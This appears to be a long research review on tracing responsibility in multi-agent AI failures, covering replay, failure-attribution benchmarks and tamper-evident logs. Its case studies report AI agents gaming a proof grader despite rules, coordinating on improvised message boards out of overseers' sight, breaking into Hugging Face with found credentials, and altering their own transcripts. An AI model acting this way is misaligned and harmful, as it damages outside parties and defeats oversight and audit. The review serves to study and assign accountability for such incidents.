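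Rollouts can be slow. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), evaluating one group of models on a standard set of questions took 320 model calls and about 32 seconds. If each rollout took 32 seconds and they ran one at a time, the exact calculation would take a little over a day for 5 agents and more than a century for 20. The 5,000 sampled orders for 20 agents would take 37 days. Running rollouts in parallel shortens these times but requires the same amount of computation.

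Giving each action its own share requires even more rollouts. Twenty agents that take 50 steps each produce 1,000 actions, so a single order needs about 1,000 rollouts. *AgentSoV* (2026) avoids repeated rollouts by fitting a linear model of how changes pass from one stage to the next. But a linear model adds up separate effects, so it can't fully represent a case in which either of two mistakes is enough to cause the incident. A more practical way to reduce the number of rollouts is to treat all of one company's agents as a single agent, or to calculate shares only for a few suspects.

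### What cannot be replayed

C3 is exact only if investigators can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues allow them to do this either by using recorded information, such as a tool's reply, or by drawing a random event again from the same distribution. They do not guarantee a correct result if anything else affects the rest of the run.

Outside services often fall into this last category. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of how researchers measure the value of agents' actions, names hidden state, irreversible operations and changing services as the main limits on replay. Saved replies help only while the agents send the same requests. If a change leads C to open a web page that it did not open in the original run, the record contains no reply, and the live page may have changed since. For web-browsing tasks,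 *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to predict whether the edited run would have succeeded. The prediction may be useful, but nobody has run the agents to check it.

The provider may also have withdrawn the model version that A used, in which case investigators can replay the incident only with a substitute. In Gonuguntla's study, changing the model early altered the first action about three times in four. Investigators also can't run an unchanged control with the original model to measure the effect of the substitution. Companies that run their own models can avoid this problem by keeping a copy, but most customers of a hosted model can't keep one.

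People's reactions are the hardest part of an incident to reproduce. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of an assistant's replies in a finished conversation, then continues with the messages the user originally sent. This works if the user would still have written the same messages. But a customer who received a correct bill would not have sent the recorded complaint about a wrong one, and an assistant that reads the complaint may apologise for an error it never made. A simulated customer could respond to the correct bill, but the result would then depend on how well the simulation matched the real person.

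Investigators can sometimes avoid the problem by studying an earlier outcome. Replaying the report team could show whether the false export figure would still have been published, because everything up to publication happened among the agents. It could not show whether a reader who lost money relying on the figure would have made the same investment without it.

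## Naming the responsible agent from logs

When investigators can't replay an incident, they may still have a log of what each agent wrote and in what order. Failure attribution is the task of reading the log of a failed run and naming the agent and step responsible. Most methods don't rerun the system, so a person or a language model has to judge what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

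### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task in its usual form and introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled to answer a particular question, and they average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and average about 52 steps. The longest has 130.

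Each log has a label that names one agent and the step at which it made the *decisive error*. A mistake is decisive if it was a but-for cause of the failure, meaning that replacing it with a correct action would have led to success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusting to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest gets the label.

Three experts wrote the labels. Each took a third of the logs and marked the 15% to 30% of cases they were unsure about. They discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, partly because the experts had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the missing information was there.

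Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the decisive error in three ways:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

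The best scores in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step, averaged over tests with and without giving the method the correct answer to the team's original question. On the Magentic-One logs, no method named the right step more than 8.77% of the time. The agent is easier to name because each agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

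### Following an error through the log

A mistake can show up in every later step that relies on it, so a method has to separate the agent that introduced it from those that passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. One step ran code that correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer.

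Many newer methods start by drawing a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps. BLADE then checks whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully in the most important of these handoffs. In tests on four sets of logs, the graph alone gave mixed results, but adding the handoff checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, report the highest scores on the full benchmark. Their method has four stages:

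1. A language model links each request to its result and each claim to the later steps that use it. If the log is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.
2. It lists every step that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspect step got its information, and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error.
4. It compares the suspects and judges which correction would have rescued the run.

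In one log, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, an assistant compared two top-ten lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, the team reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps, found that the table was right and the comparison wrong, and identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the experts had.

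Using GLM-5.2 and without being given the correct answer, DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of logs and the right step in 52.7%. The original all-at-once format scored 62.5% and 17.9% with the same model, so most of the gain in finding steps came from the method rather than a better model. Tracing how errors spread was an important part of the method, since step accuracy fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues kept the same suspects but removed the links between errors.

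The gap between all-at-once judging and DeFA is smaller if near misses count. All-at-once judging came within one step of the labeled step in 46.7% of logs, compared with 57.1% for DeFA. It was off by exactly one step in more than a quarter of the logs, and a developer who looked at the step it named would probably still have spotted the agent's mistake.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that traces information backwards from the final failure, then forwards to mark where an error entered, changed or disappeared. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search supplies at most two suspects, and a language model judges which repair would have prevented the failure. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on teams assembled by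 an algorithm fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

EMFA got its best results with GPT-4o, an old model. With three newer models, it found only about 40% of the steps on those same logs, which is odd if the method mainly needs good reasoning. EMFA includes rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the agent that carried it out. Perhaps its rules and prompts suit GPT-4o and this benchmark's labels especially well.

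*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a dependency graph with imagined corrections. A language model writes a corrected version of the entire log. To score step 5, the method replaces steps 1 to 5 with their corrected versions, keeps the original steps from 6 onwards, and has a model predict the outcome. It measures how close the prediction is to the correct answer, then subtracts the closeness obtained when only steps 1 to 4 are corrected. This resembles a Shapley calculation that uses only the order in which the steps happened. The method also needs the correct answer, which investigators may not have.

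### Trained tracers and methods for several errors

Another approach is to train a model to find decisive errors. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer was trained from the small model Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Its developers obtained training examples by replaying failed runs with corrections and by injecting faults. *StepFinder* (2026) used a language model to rewrite failed runs so that each contained a different root error, which produced more than 4,000 training logs.

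The table combines the published results for all 184 logs, giving each log equal weight.

| Method | Language model | Given the correct answer? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | No | 24% | 14% |
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B, with extra training | No | 64% | 32% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Not reported | 43% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 69% | 45% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | No | 72% | 53% |

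The order of the middle rows means little, because the methods used different models and each score, based on only 184 logs, has a margin of error of about seven points. Log length matters more, since DeFA found the right step in just 17.2% of the logs with 33 to 130 steps, and a large team that works for days will produce far longer logs.

All of these methods return one error per log. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) try to find every error. They use a graph that connects kinds of error rather than messages. It records, for example, that one kind tends to come before another and makes it more likely. They tested some of these links by repairing the earlier error and continuing the run with the tools' original replies. After a language model first lists the errors in a log, the graph indicates what else to look for.

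Hou and colleagues tested EDGE on other benchmarks. On one set of logs, it raised GPT-oss-120B's score for identifying the kinds of error present from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100. The model's score for identifying both the kind of error and its location rose from 4.6 to 9.5, so it is still far from producing a complete list of what went wrong and where.

Ma and colleagues (a different group from DoVer's) introduced CDC-MAS in 2025. It combines Shapley values with causal discovery, which estimates cause and effect from recorded data. A Shapley value requires many outcomes, but a static log contains only one of them, so the shares CDC-MAS assigns depend on its estimated causal model rather than on observed outcomes, as they would with live replay.

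### Errors that give themselves away

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that Who&When has few logs and that its decisive errors tend to come early. A much larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's developers took successful runs, injected an error into each, and kept only those that then failed. The labels therefore come from a change made to the run, not from an expert's guess. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs.

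Injected errors can be easy to find because the injection process leaves clues in the log. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games. The injection process left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, and so could not compare a claim with anything earlier, found every error. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of them.

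Xu and Gao then trained two small models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with ones that agents made on their own. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found more of the injected errors than GPT-4.1 did (65.7% versus 48.1%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% versus 54.5%). The types of task also differed between the injected and natural errors, which may explain part of this.

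Xu and Gao did not test AgenTracer or DeFA. But a tracer trained on injected faults could easily learn such cues, so a company should test it on natural failures from its own agents before relying on it.

### What fuller records add

The Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not everything they read. If an agent publishes a false figure, the log may not show whether the agent received the figure in a message or made it up. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers cannot reliably identify the decisive error from outputs alone.

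TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs that records each agent's instructions and inputs, its tools' outputs and the design of the system. An AI agent with access to the correct answer for each task searched these records for the error.

| What the investigating agent had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system details | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
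| Full records | 66% | 30% |
| Full records and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Full records added 13 percentage points to step accuracy, and rerunning the system added only about 3 more. For a company deciding what to keep, saving every agent's inputs is probably the better first step. Chen and colleagues tested only general-purpose judging methods, though, so the gain might differ for methods that trace errors through a graph.

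### Are the labels right?

An error is decisive if correcting that step would make the run succeed. The experts who labelled Who&When judged this by reading the logs, without correcting the step and rerunning the system. EMFA does the same, and Liao and colleagues say they chose this to match how the experts worked. DeFA's 52.7% is therefore a rate of agreement with expert judgement, and nobody knows how often correcting the chosen steps would have made the runs succeed.

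Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader can't tell from a finished log what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They cite a study of 150 logs that found failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs. In their own analysis of an agent-safety benchmark, 84.9% of the successful attacks had arrived through replies from outside services. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks by that route.

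Experts also disagree about which steps to blame. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and only one specialist marked 56.1% of them. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one specialist might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

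Those figures probably make the labels look worse than they are, because marking every harmful step leaves more room for disagreement than choosing the decisive one. The TraceElephant experts independently chose one agent and one step per log, and their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable, but the experts still disagreed on many steps.

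Language models are better at this task than Who&When suggests, according to In and colleagues, who attribute the low scores to insisting on one right answer. They gave credit for ranking steps in roughly the order of the specialists' votes, and every model they tested did better than chance. Their criticism of the scoring is fair, but the scoring can't fully explain the low results. DeFA nearly tripled the step accuracy of the all-at-once format with the same model and labels, so the early methods must have missed errors that the experts could see.

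### One name for several causes

Several steps can meet the definition even if everyone agrees about what would have happened. In the export-figure example, only C's mistake is decisive if A and B would otherwise have supplied nothing. If A and B would each have supplied the correct figure, all three mistakes are decisive, and the label goes to whichever of A and B wrote first. This assigns the whole error to that agent, whereas the Shapley value would divide it equally among the three.

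TraceElephant uses a different rule. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and could still do so, the decisive step is the one where it fails to. C would therefore get the label in both cases. A method that reconstructs the incident correctly could still be marked wrong on one of the two benchmarks.

When no single correction would prevent the failure, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce it most. In one Who&When log, a team of agents was debugging a program in an obscure language. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and an assistant made up a solution from them. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting either of the first two steps would have helped without fully solving the problem, so they name the assistant. A reader who sees only the assistant's name won't learn that it was working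 from incomplete information.

In practice, a developer often needs only one step that can be fixed. If correcting any of three mistakes would have prevented the failure, it hardly matters which one the method identifies. A wrong answer also does little harm when the developer can test the repair by live replay and try another step if it fails.

Some evidence suggests that imperfect attributions are useful in this way. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a system that rewrites an agent's written instructions after studying its past runs. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own analysis of failures, rising from 63% to 78% in the best case. The developers needed to know only whether the new instructions worked better, not whether DeFA had found *the* cause of each failure.

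An insurer or a court can't test a name in this way, and even the best method names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When logs. Each of those logs also has a responsible agent to find, whereas tests with the audit system Audita found that AI judges may name a culprit even when there is none. A name inferred from a log is therefore at most a reason to investigate that agent first when deciding who pays.

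## What incidents in working systems reveal

Hundreds of agents in a working system may misbehave in the same way over several days, even though no experimenter assigned them a treatment. Investigators then have to work out whether the agents influenced one another or would all have misbehaved anyway.

### Influence or similarity

Suppose two copies of one model, A and B, attempt the same 200 tasks without communicating. Half the tasks are hard. Each copy errs on 60% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, and among tasks of equal difficulty, the two copies' errors are independent.

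| Tasks | Both err | Only A errs | Only B errs | Neither errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| 100 easy | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 | 37 | 33 | 33 | 97 |

Agents A and B have had no contact, yet B errs on 37 of the 70 tasks where A errs (53%) and on 33 of the 130 where A doesn't (25%). Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that A's mistakes double B's error rate.

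Looking at hard and easy tasks separately removes the gap, but investigators rarely know exactly which tasks were hard. If their labels were right 80% of the time, a gap of 16 percentage points would remain among the tasks labelled hard, and 25 points among those labelled easy.

Shalizi and Thomas showed in 2011 that this problem is general in social networks. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so friends may behave alike even if neither influences the other. If nobody has recorded the traits that brought them together, researchers need further assumptions to separate influence from similarity using behaviour alone. AI agents often share a model and a task, so they too may behave alike without influencing each other. They may also choose what to read, and an agent already looking for a way to cheat is more likely to open a message about cheating. The comparison between agents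 with and without cheating neighbours in Vaid's networks has the same weakness.

### An invalid proof in a shared library

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study that Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2026, in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions forbade cheating. They could post on a public board, message one another, and read a library to which the platform added every proof an automated grader accepted.

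The agents solved 37 of the problems honestly in about an hour. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw in the grader and used it to get an invalid proof accepted. Other agents found such proofs in the library, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

Records in prover-theta's memory and the proof library point to it as the source. It noted the discovery in its memory, and the library kept the accepted proofs, so investigators could look for the earliest invalid one. An agent that opened an invalid proof, analysed it and wrote down the method had evidently learned the method from that proof, though several copies of the same model might have found the flaw separately.

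| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated, dismissing the rules outright | 9% |
| Cheated after first refusing | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The agents that first refused to cheat and later did provide the best evidence of influence, because each can be compared with its own earlier behaviour. After seeing others' invalid proofs accepted, one wrote that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff". But each problem closed permanently once an agent had solved it, so honest agents were also running out of problems. Some may have cheated for that reason rather than because others' cheating made it seem acceptable.

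The cheating also affected agents that never noticed it, because cheating teammates took problems those agents could have worked on. An exposure mapping that recorded only whether an agent had opened an invalid proof would count them as unexposed.

Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, but much of the cheating apparently followed from one discovery. The objections may have spread too, since one agent audited the library and then alerted three others. Estimating a cheating rate of 14%, with a margin of error of about seven points, would require the agents to have acted independently. The incident is a single observation of how often such swarms start to cheat. At the usual 95% level, one outbreak in one swarm is compatible with any probability from 2.5% to 100%.

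The researchers had also set out to study collaboration, and a swarm that behaved well might have attracted much less attention, so this swarm was not a random choice. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it probably wasn't a fluke. But even a precise rate from repeated runs would apply only to that model, those problems and that flawed grader.

### Tracing an intrusion to its source

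In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised on an internal server. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days examining the evidence at OpenAI.

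Neither company could attribute the intrusion from its own records alone. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had records of the agents but had not connected them with the intrusion. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

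OpenAI's August technical report explains how the two investigations were connected. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and it had also seen the same account and the name of OpenAI's server. Together, these details identified the company responsible for the agents, which is what Reid and colleagues call principal attribution.

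Identifying the model took longer. In July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", Axios reported. By late August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How complete the records were

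Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for their authors. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a likely author for six more.

This check mattered because an earlier set of about 285 transcripts was far less complete. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion, yet about three quarters of a sample of messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts were not in it. Anyone who relied on that set could easily have credited the wrong agents with starting things.

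Even the larger set had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Some claims about which agent did something first are therefore uncertain. For example, agents on the board learned one method of altering their own transcripts from a particular agent, but three others seem to have managed something similar earlier. Those three may not have publicised their methods well, or the estimated times may be wrong.

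The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected any.

### Finding a first mover

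The records show an early agent for most steps, but it is not the same agent throughout. The May entry below comes from OpenAI, and the others come from Wijk and colleagues.

| Step | Earliest known agent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a note for other agents, during training | Unnamed | May 12 |
| Posting on the main July board | PHASEONE10841 | July 8 |
| Suggesting a search for Hugging Face credentials | PHASEONE10841 | July 9 |
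| Finding working credentials | 38148c | July 10 |
| Extracting data from a Hugging Face server | 38148c | July 11 |
| Running commands on a Hugging Face server | JAN183411 | July 11 |

PHASEONE10841 started the board that the attackers used, but it may not have been a but-for cause of the attack. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, without its knowledge, and could have gathered there instead. This resembles the case of the editor who used the first message to arrive and never opened the second. PHASEONE10841's board was still part of what actually happened, even if another would have served the same purpose.

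No single agent directed everything. An agent called PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

An incident's causal history should include people's decisions as well as the agents' actions. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

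### Copying and reinvention on the board

Several agents created personal mailboxes on the board. The transcripts suggest that the habit didn't simply spread from one agent to the others, as it would appear to on a chart of mailboxes over time. One agent made a mailbox on July 9, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent made one because the board had become crowded. It described the idea in its reasoning as a new convention, so Wijk and colleagues think it invented mailboxes independently. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and then made its own.

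An agent's account of where an idea came from can be wrong. When other agents began posting on the board, PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but Wijk and colleagues think PHASEONE10841 had inspired the others.

OpenAI's technical report describes how, on July 9, two agents gained control of the machine that hosted their test environment, the second "independently". But according to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, the board already contained code for gaining that kind of access by early afternoon. To establish independence, an investigator would need to show that the second agent had not read the code or learned of it from another agent that had.

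Deleting agents' messages doesn't necessarily remove those agents' influence either. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the server, which erased an earlier board. Agents started new boards on July 8, when none of the old messages remained. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, and that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The new agents may therefore have inherited the habit through the model's weights rather than rediscovering it independently.

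The evidence of influence is stronger for the attack itself. On July 11, after one agent extracted data from Hugging Face and another posted a way to reproduce the result, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many had been working on other projects until then, so a fixed difference in model or task can't explain the timing. But the post gave agents both a new means of attack and an example, and these figures can't show how much each contributed.

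The transcripts also can't show what the agents would have done without the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but it selected the main set of transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so Wijk and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that never encountered it.

A simple comparison with the other agents would have been misleading because their tasks differed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Those that found it may have been especially receptive to messages that justified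 what they were doing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which one message seems to have changed an agent's decision. The agent wrote that it should not harm outside infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Replaying the run without that post could test whether it would have continued anyway, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Other agents declined to take part even after reading the board.

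### Where the accounts differ

Some accounts of an incident differ only in what they count. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's timeline, in which the first recovered action dates from July 9. Counted from that action, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, but activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted only two and a half. OpenAI dates the compromise from July 11, which is consistent with the shorter period.

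The accounts also differ on the number of credentials found. OpenAI says one agent found 14 on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues say it quickly found two. The figures may refer to different moments in the same search, but neither account explains the difference.

A disagreement about the agents' motives matters more. OpenAI describes the search for solutions to the assigned tasks as a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, about 60 were classified as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many had both motives, and the investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

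The accounts differ most sharply on whether agents altered the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI doesn't count a faithful record of a faked tool result as an altered log. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were too minor to change the overall account of what happened, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

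### Accounts that outlast a test run

Names in a log can also point to the wrong agent when agents share accounts. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anderson, agents in different runs coordinated through public code repositories, and some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

When an agent makes a change through an account that another agent opened, an investigator who reads only the account name might attribute the change to the wrong agent. Recording a separate identifier for every run would help prevent this. Material in a public repository can also influence runs that begin long after its author has stopped, as in the contaminated test runs that Casheekar and Tangirala studied. Tracing that influence requires a record of what each run read.

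### What incident registries can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of public disclosures involving AI agents. Each record includes a supporting quotation and indicates whether anyone was harmed or a researcher only showed that harm was possible.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. This share does not measure how likely an agent is to cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. It also depends heavily on who publishes the records, rising to 31% without the largest source and 40% without the ten largest.

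Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Harm appears to rise steeply with an agent's autonomy, but so does the share of records that come from real events. Most of the other records describe vulnerabilities that researchers reported or demonstrated, and these seldom involve actual harm.

| Autonomy | Records | From attacks or failures in use | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
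| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of record types, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and no longer rose steeply. The 41% for systems that need approval is based on only three real events.

It can be unclear whether the agent acted at all, and Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable on this point. Each campaign also gets one record, however many agents took part, so the number of records is a poor measure of the scale of harm.

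Registries are more useful for showing that something has happened at least once. This one contains 92 failures that occurred without an attacker, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, an agent-security benchmark, involve one. Developers who tested only against such attacks would miss a type of failure that has already caused real losses. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they acknowledge.

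### Better evidence from the next incident

Saving agents' inputs helps investigators trace errors, but to study influence they also need to know when each agent opened each message or file. An agent that cheated before seeing or hearing about a teammate's cheat can't have copied it. Investigators can therefore use reading times to identify agents that acted independently, but not to prove influence, because an agent that read a cheat might have cheated anyway. The times should come from a system that the agents can't alter, which is one reason for tamper-evident logs.

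Investigators can also compare each agent's behavior just before and just after it reads a message. Suppose 20% of agents cheat in the hour before they first open a message board, and 50% cheat in the hour after. Comparing the same agents removes fixed differences between models and tasks, but agents may cheat more the longer they work, so the board may not have caused the whole increase. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the board as they used more reasoning.

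A fairer comparison would include agents that had worked just as long on similar tasks but hadn't yet found the board. If their cheating rose from 20% to 35% over the same period, the board would account for 15 points of the 30-point rise among agents that found it. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if agents look for a board when they get stuck.

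The comparison is more convincing when the agents' own choices don't determine the timing. OpenAI's deletion of the earlier board meets that condition, but the company also fixed security flaws at about the same time, which makes the deletion's effect hard to isolate. Early on July 12, all eleven main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had stopped, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But a large share of the ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so the fall doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered.

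Unplanned restarts might provide better evidence. They returned some OpenAI agents to an earlier state, erasing their recent memories but leaving the board intact. Until the agents that had forgotten a particular message read it again, investigators could compare them with similar agents that still remembered it. The restarts came in waves, and Wijk and colleagues found only weak signs that agents caused any of them.

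A negative control is a comparison in which influence is impossible, so any association must have another explanation. In a variation on the earlier example of A and B, B can read A's answers. When A errs on a task that B would have gotten right on its own, B adopts the error 30% of the time. A third copy, C, attempts the same tasks but has no contact with A or B.

| Agent compared with B | B errs when that agent errs | B errs when it doesn't | Gap |
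|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose answers B reads | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
| C, whose answers B can't read | 59% | 29% | 30 points |

The 30-point gap for C can't be the result of C influencing B, so most of the 42-point gap for A probably isn't influence either. Subtracting C's gap from A's gives an estimate of 12 points for A's influence. On the tasks where A errs, reading A's answers actually raises B's error rate by 14 points, from 53% to 67%. The 12-point estimate is slightly low because C tends to err on the same tasks as A, so C's gap includes some of A's influence on B.

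## Signed records, duties and legal responsibility

Proving that one agent's mistake caused a customer's loss may not be enough to make anyone pay for it. The company that runs the agent can dispute the log or reply that the agent did exactly what it was told, and the agent itself has no money. Holding somebody responsible also requires a trustworthy record, a duty that existed before the incident, and a person or company that answers for the agent.

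### Records that nobody can quietly change

According to *Mandato* (2026), ordinary application logs are nearly worthless in a dispute because they are unsigned and incomplete and can be altered. Agents in the OpenAI incident did alter some of the transcripts.

Cryptography can help show who wrote a message and whether a log has been changed. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify, so an author can't easily disown a signed message. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if the file does. An operator can seal a log by combining the hashes of, say, an hour's messages into one hash and giving every company involved a copy of it. The log is then *tamper-evident*, because it will no longer match those copies if someone alters or deletes a message.

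Reid and colleagues point out that a company that signs a record commits itself to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a log's integrity (nobody has changed it) from its completeness (nothing is missing). In Zhao's example, a firm's mail gateway has a record of an agent's email, but the firm's authorization server has no record of permission to send it. An investigator with only the agent's own log might not notice the missing permission, because agents often record their own approvals. *Mandato* therefore proposes a separate signed document, the mandate, which sets out what an agent may do and is enforced by software that the agent can't bypass.

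### How Audita reaches a verdict

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a signed record with a method for judging causes and duties. Du and Chen designed it mainly for AI models that direct robots, but it can cover any agents that send messages. Each message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect the author intends, such as a new speed for a robot. The system rejects commands that cite no earlier messages, and recipients acknowledge every delivery, so a lost message leaves a trace.

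After an incident, an investigator specifies the bad outcome, and Audita follows the citations back to every message that led to it. It then works through four steps:

1. It drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome. If C published the false export figure from A's message and never opened B's, B's message drops out.
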